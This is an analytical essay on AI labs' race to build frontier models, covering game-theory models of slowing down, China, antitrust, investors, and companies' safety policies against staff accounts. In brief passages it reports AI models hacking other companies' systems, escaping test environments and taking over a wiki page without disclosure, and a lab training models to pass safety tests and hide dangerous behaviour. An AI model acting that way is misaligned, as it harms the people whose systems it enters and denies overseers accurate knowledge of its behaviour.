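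The threshold also depends on how bad it is for a company to slow down alone. If that outcome scored 1.5 instead of 1, a company with one rival should slow down whenever *q* was above a third. A company that overestimates the harm of a short delay may therefore race when it doesn't need to.

### Which game the insiders describe

Most of the insiders describe an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too. Axios called the labs' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in that game a company would keep racing even after all its rivals had stopped. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did, and Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. The July staff statement also makes most sense if the signers' companies would want to use the tools it asks for.

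AI companies are less sure of their rivals' willingness to slow down than of their own. Favaro and Clark also wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues during a pause could take the lead. Companies face the same incentive in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race because it suspects that its rivals would rather race alone. Public statements can't remove this suspicion, since a company that hoped to race alone would also call for everyone to slow down.

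Verification is therefore nearly enough to prevent a race in an assurance game, because no company wants to race once it can see that the others have slowed down. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for racing. With the scores above, a fine worth more than one point would make slowing down the better choice.

If one company breaks an agreement to slow down, its rivals can also penalise it by going back to racing. Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each values next month's score at 90% of this month's. A company that secretly races scores 4 a month instead of 3 until its rival notices, after which both race for good and score 2. Cheating lowers the company's total score if the rival notices within six months, and raises it if the rival takes seven or more. The threat fails if the cheat expects to win permanently before its rival notices, which is one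 reason recursive self-improvement makes agreements harder.

For now, the checking would be poor. Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and Leicht points out that the industry has not agreed what to measure, which could be, for example, what the models can do or how much computing power goes into developing new ones.

Whether companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game can depend on how dangerous they think AI is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, uses a race in which two developers who always play safe average 59 points each. If one switches to unsafe development, it gets 121.6 points unless a disaster wipes out its score. Two unsafe developers average 68 points each before any disaster, so both would be better off playing safe if the chance of disaster were above about 13%. But if players can only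 be always safe or always unsafe, racing is the only stable outcome when that chance is below about 51.5%. Between 13% and 51.5%, they are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 51.5% and 92%, racing and safety are both stable, which makes the race a coordination game. Above 92%, only safety is stable.

These thresholds depend on invented prizes, so they aren't comparable to Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction. In this game, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, but an AI that escaped human control could harm a careful company as much as a reckless one. Slowing down alone would therefore protect a real company less than it protects a player.

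### How safety gets traded for speed

In those games a company can only slow down or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. In this model, each team chooses how much safety to give up, and whoever finishes first wins everything.

Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its progress is *c* − *s*, because precautions take time, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's victory is as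 bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, it ties with a rival that takes no precautions at all, so the rival can't profitably overtake it. If it chose any more, the rival could win by being more reckless. The leader therefore spends its whole lead on safety and nothing beyond that, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4 the rival is less willing to gamble, and the leader can afford a safety level of 0.5. In general,

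winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Anything that makes losing more bearable therefore makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one such measure, a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits from AI.

Adding teams raises the risk because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and there are *n* teams, the average risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

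Knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the risk in the same example is 1 − 1/n for n teams, or 50% with two and 80% with five. A team that knows a rival is right behind it also knows that cutting safety could decide the race, while a team without any of this information might be cutting safety for no benefit.

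Armstrong's result seems to count against openness between labs, but a newer model leads to a different conclusion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this kind of game. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react, whereas companies that keep watching each other can speed up when a rival does. Real companies are more like the second case. An inspector who reported whether a lab had kept its promises, without revealing how strong its models were, might avoid both problems.

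*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also suggests that companies do better to start slowing down early. When the two companies it considers are equally advanced and only slightly past what is safe, they can both pause until safety catches up. If they have gone far past it, they race, presumably because the wait would be too long. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it never rules out racing, even if safety improves almost as fast as the companies could develop AI.

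Armstrong's model helps show how a company that is ahead can use its lead to take precautions, but the model's percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that the race has a single finish line and that every precaution slows a company down. If AI companies are in a long contest with many releases, losing a few weeks matters much less.

### What a short delay costs

According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead stopped for six weeks, it would still be about seven weeks ahead, while a company level with its rival would fall six weeks behind. The second company could lose customers, but it could still compete.

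Automated research might change this, because each week of work would produce a bigger improvement. But the follower would still reach the same point six weeks later unless the leader could use its advantage to stop it, for example by buying up scarce chips or winning customers who won't switch back. The fear that a short delay is fatal depends on something like this happening within weeks. That might happen, but the insiders rarely explain how.

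The short interruptions of 2026 did not make OpenAI or Anthropic fall behind. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. On 8 September OpenAI still revealed an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, that had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring, and in September Karpf still described it as winning the race. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and in November it delayed its next model. None of these cases shows what would happen if a company stopped for a year. Outsiders also can't measure the gaps between companies very well, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

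Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has said that stopping training models while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). That may be true of stopping altogether, but it assumes that the risk comes only from the leading company. In 2026, several companies' models broke into other people's computers during tests. Each of those companies could have prevented its own incident by taking more time, whatever its rivals did.

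### The argument about China

In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. Amodei partly agrees, since he opposes a pause in part to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

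Bessent is right that China has not agreed to slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position reflects current geopolitics and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

It is less clear whether China could take the lead. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient in AI development. According to The Decoder, an analysis in the paper puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs are still close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, American computing power rented in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation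 because it was defending export controls that also hold back its competitors. If the explanation is right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

The education writer Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks what the country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. This second question is hard for Amodei to answer, because he himself warns of losing control of AI, and if that happened, it would matter little which country had built it.

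The China argument also gives a single company less reason not to slow down than people often assume. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI and Google did not, America's lead over China would be about the same. The argument does limit how long all the American companies can slow down together, which is roughly as long as their lead over China. A joint delay of a few months could fit within that lead, but a delay of several years would probably require China's agreement.

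Bessent's position has become a little less absolute since then. According to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, he said in October that the US would propose a system with China for warning each other of AI incidents, and that AI labs must own their risks. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on superintelligence that would let them share ways of testing advanced models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Sharing test methods falls far short of inspecting each other's training runs, but inspections would be hard to imagine if the two governments didn't talk about AI at all.

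### Antitrust law

Companies in an assurance game need to tell each other that they would slow down if the others did. In the United States, doing so can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that this could have harmed paying subscribers.

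According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails and instead treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating. These are only allegations, and several people can call for slower progress without having agreed to anything. But the threat of triple damages gives a company's lawyers good reason to discourage the conversations that a joint slowdown would require.

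The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion of a broad exemption is reasonable, but a narrow waiver for safety work would be easier to defend.

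The obstacles to a joint slowdown don't stop a company from slowing down alone, because it wouldn't need a waiver, a treaty or a way to verify anyone else's behaviour. They are therefore also reasons to take a unilateral slowdown more seriously.

### Investors

Training frontier models costs so much that a lab has to keep raising money. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it published its June report. By late summer it was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. A company would find it awkward to make such a claim and then announce that it was slowing down while its competitors weren't.

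A joint slowdown would be easier to explain to shareholders because no company would fall behind the others, but it would still be expensive. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations of AI growth, so even a government that wanted a slowdown would have to worry about people's savings.

These figures show an incentive to hurry, but they don't show an investor ordering a lab to go faster. Anthropic may also be freer than most labs to resist that incentive. It has had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf, and it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits.

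### A cautious company in the race

Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to explain why people worried about AI would found another company and join a race that could be dangerous. He argues that a careful company at the frontier publishes safety methods its rivals can adopt and attracts staff and customers who care about safety, so the others have to match it. When he hires people who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

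Critics charge that a cautious company still speeds up the race by joining it. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that the strategy works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". For example, Pachocki says OpenAI thinks it must automate research to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic is one of the companies pushing that frontier forward. One study reviewed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

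Armstrong's model gives a rough idea of how much good the newcomer would have to do. Under the same assumptions as before, when teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to three lowers the winner's average safety from 33% to 25%. To offset that, the third team would have to raise the winner's safety by a third through its example or published methods. A real company could raise it by more or less than that.

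The evidence that rivals copy Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. But the British government had also asked the companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence on them. Amodei's story about recruits is plausible, although he is describing his own company's influence. The strategy also assumes that careful companies can build powerful AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about this more than he argues for it.

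Slowing down is probably the hardest safety practice to spread by example. A rival may gain staff or customers by copying a popular safety practice, but it would give up the chance to overtake if it also slowed down. In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, so he doesn't seem to expect other companies to slow down just because Anthropic does.

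## Safety promises compared with what staff describe

Competition gives AI companies a motive to neglect safety, but that doesn't show they have done so. Many staff say their companies put speed ahead of safety, and the companies deny it. Outsiders can't easily check a complaint about priorities, but they can check some of the facts behind it, such as how long testers had with a model, how much computing power a safety team received, and what a policy said before the company rewrote it. The evidence is strongest where a company's own documents confirm what its staff say. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, whose former employees have talked the most.

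### How long companies test a model

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that promised the White House that they would test their models for serious risks before releasing them. They did not say how long the tests would take.

OpenAI released GPT-4o the following May. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the testing began. Someone from the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but it wasn't the best way to do it. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is fairly strong evidence, because the two sides agree that the tests took one week and disagree only about whether that was enough.

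In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers now had days for work that used to take months. Some had less than a week to test a model called o3. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI said it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The safety framework it published days later combined automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder.

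That is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run, but some tests can't be sped up. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of how dangerous its models' knowledge of biology was. Anthropic itself found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The number of days spent testing is still a poor measure on its own. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also got no warning about Mythos 5 from its tests, and a few more weeks of the same tests might not have helped.

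OpenAI took longer over Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the past few days, it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI ran more tests, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

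| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | six months | testing before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | one week | tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | less than a week | the time some testers had |
| Astra | September 2026 | almost four weeks | from the first public warning to release |

The figures cover different things, so they can't show a precise trend, and they don't support the claim that testing gets shorter every year. OpenAI spent more time testing Astra once it had evidence of danger, though far less than it had spent on GPT-4, a much weaker model.

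Staff have also questioned whether anyone acts on the results. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said it rarely seemed to slow anything down. For example, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft initially denied this to the New York Times but later told the paper that the tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's admission makes it one of the best-supported claims by a former employee about a safety process.

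### The computing power OpenAI promised

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. The team was supposed to work out how to control superintelligence within that time.

OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to reporting by Jeremy Kahn that Lazzaro summarised in May 2024. Kahn's sources said the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had made the same complaint in public, and Sam Altman did not dispute it in his reply. OpenAI has never published the team's allocation, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was. But the complaint is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance, because a named team leader and several anonymous colleagues described the same problem.

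The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be 20% of the total in the first year, about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. In that case, OpenAI could have kept the promise and still spent almost all of its computing power on other things by 2027.

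The four-year period also let OpenAI put off its commitment by saying that most of the computing power would come later. It never had to do this, because it dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that monitoring its models took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running them. OpenAI took on this large amount of computing within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. It was used to run safety checks, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to invent better ones.

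### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has closed or divided several other safety teams since then. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for very powerful AI. Early in 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of benefiting humanity. All seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by mid-August.

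OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

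The disagreement is mostly about the word "disbanded". Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff in other teams now handle separate risks, and that nobody seems to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team was looking at all the risks together any more. That could matter because an attack by an AI system might involve hacking and deception at once. But a specialist who works beside the people training a model may notice a problem sooner than a separate team would.

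The new arrangement had its first big test about a week later, when OpenAI slowed Astra down. Someone at the company was therefore still doing the assessments and able to delay a release.

Several leaders also left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Senior people in other parts of the company were leaving too, and executives change jobs for many reasons, so these departures are weak evidence that OpenAI cares less about safety. They are better evidence of a practical problem, because when three or four safety leaders leave in a few months, their successors have to learn the job while the models improve.

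### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, regardless of what its rivals did. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

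Anthropic began loosening the details of its commitments in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time its models reached the previous level. In May, the month it first put one level's safeguards into effect, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, not from a few employees stealing it. The explanation is plausible, but it is awkward to relax a standard in the month it first applies.

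The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

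Anthropic gave three reasons. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable governments "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass, but said it had rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

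Anthropic was blunter with journalists. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. In this case, the company publicly gave the race as its reason, which supports staff who say that the race weakens safety rules.

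### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
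| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Do at least as well as they do, and delay as needed to achieve it |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise closely resembles what the leader does in Armstrong's race model, where the leading team slows down for safety only as far as its lead allows. The table leaves out the situation that worried staff describe most often, in which several companies are level and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, and it added a clarification about this in April.

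A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, which together improve training 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is a very high threshold, and a company could find its models hard to control long before reaching it.

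In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense if the danger is a sharp acceleration in progress, but less so if the danger is handing research to systems that people can't check, which could happen at any speed.

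The rewrite also made some rules stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic set up the trust to represent the public interest in its governance. But since July, the company only has to show the full reports to 200 employees, less than 4% of its staff of more than 5,000. Anthropic says that some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. That is probably true, but fewer staff can now tell whether the public version is fair.

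Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust safety promises from any lab. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so changing it did not break the policy's own rules. But people had relied on the promise to pause because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Anthropic removed the promise before that happened. By its own account, the situation in which a careful company pauses and careless ones take over "has not yet arisen".

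Anthropic has since behaved better than its new policy requires. In November 2026 it unilaterally delayed its next model. But staff and outsiders could have demanded a pause under the old policy, and now they mostly have to hope that the executives choose one.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion. The most disputed addition says that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

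In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set conditions for making an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it appears. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second one may add little to the danger, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards and still meet the condition. Each company could then use the others' carelessness as a reason to lower its own safeguards. The public admission is more useful because people would at least know when this was happening.

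Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies closely, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new structure was more sensible. He also welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the old version had covered in one frustrating sentence. But OpenAI rarely specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

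### The order to halt development

In 2026, unlike Anthropic's new policy, OpenAI's framework still explicitly required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the critical level, until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. In May, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, several critics argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the critical level, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The models had worked alone for days and used previously unknown software flaws against another company. Johnson admitted that the definition of the critical level was vague. It refers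 to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the models used may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say whether its models had reached that level, but said that it was conducting a thorough review.

A similar dispute arose in February, when critics said that OpenAI had skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated high for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said this one had not shown that it could. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July attack plainly could.

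OpenAI acted on Astra in August by pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and promising to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and on 18 August it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new requirements.

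Whether this counts as a halt depends on how you read the framework. Development did not stop completely, which is what most people would expect "halt" to mean. But the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the necessary standards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. It could therefore have complied by writing the standards quickly. The case shows that the framework can slow a model's development at considerable cost, but also that a company can satisfy the strictest sentence in its policy without doing what outsiders thought it had promised.

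In September OpenAI went further and proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI called that an aspiration for now.

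Breaking a safety framework may also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt one since August 2025, so a regulator could have to interpret a vague sentence in a voluntary document.

### Public words and private beliefs

Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders can hardly check this without knowing what the executives said in private. Coxon's colleagues confirmed the fear, but that doesn't show how much any particular executive had played it down.

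Coxon's claim doesn't seem to fit some executives. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophic consequences from AI at 25% in September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. That estimate does not seem softened. Coxon may have had other people in mind, or he may have meant that executives sound calm when they state alarming numbers.

Kokotajlo described a different gap, between what an executive says in private and what the company does. He said he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. OpenAI's spokesperson answered in general terms that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Mrinank Sharma made a similar claim about Anthropic. The Decoder quotes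 his resignation letter as saying that staff there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He gave no example, so his remark is much harder to assess than Kokotajlo's.

The broadest collection of private accounts dates from March 2024 and comes from Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes one employee who thought their lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another feared their lab couldn't contain a human-level AI, although the lab expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought their labs' security would not stop a sophisticated thief.

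Another source, who Gladstone said had direct knowledge, judged that one lab was gaming its safety tests. A company that knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass them without making it safer. The training may teach the model only to hide the dangerous behaviour.

Gladstone did not name the people or their labs, so no company could answer a specific charge. The 200 interviews also don't show that 200 people were worried, since many of the experts didn't work at a lab. These accounts are weak evidence about any one company in 2024. But later events make two of them more believable. Models escaped from test environments in 2026, and Anthropic has said that one company alone may be unable to protect its models from the most capable governments.

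Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony, which is stronger evidence than unsworn statements because a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the board as OpenAI's chief scientist, before it removed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever also testified that most of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with others. The testimony shows that Sutskever distrusted Altman, but it provides much less evidence about how OpenAI tested its models or whether it developed them too fast.

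### Lobbying against the rules they ask for

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models and require independent audits of them. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits of large developers from 2026. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier AI. The governor vetoed the bill.

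In September 2026, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused OpenAI of repeatedly lobbying against its public positions. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores isn't neutral, since he sponsored New York's AI safety law and a political group that OpenAI's president helped fund has campaigned against him.

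According to Axios, OpenAI responded on a different subject, saying that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's Dean Ball admitted, "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue." The week before, according to Fortune, evidence had emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the takeover. Even with a voluntary reporting policy, a company can still oppose laws that would let outsiders inspect it.

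OpenAI has a better defence than the one Ball gave. A company that sincerely wants audits could still object to 50 states each requiring a different kind. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts safety first among its priorities and lists accountability for frontier models under that heading. In November it let four outside organisations begin assessing its models from inside the company. The best test of its sincerity is whether it supports a specific federal bill that makes such audits compulsory, even if its lawyers dislike the bill.

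Lobbying is easier to check than private beliefs because it leaves records, such as letters, lobbyist registrations and proposed amendments. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is documented. Whether Bores's charge about Massachusetts is right depends on whether the company asked legislators there to make an audit workable or tried to prevent one.

### Anthropic goes public

These arguments were all relevant to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the company raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest sale of its kind ever.

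The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to advance AI as fast as possible.

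Most of the prominent signatories on this impressively broad list have never worked at Anthropic, so their signatures add little to what is known about its internal affairs. They also can't all object to its speed, since Verdon wants faster development. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories shared a fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks has also advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

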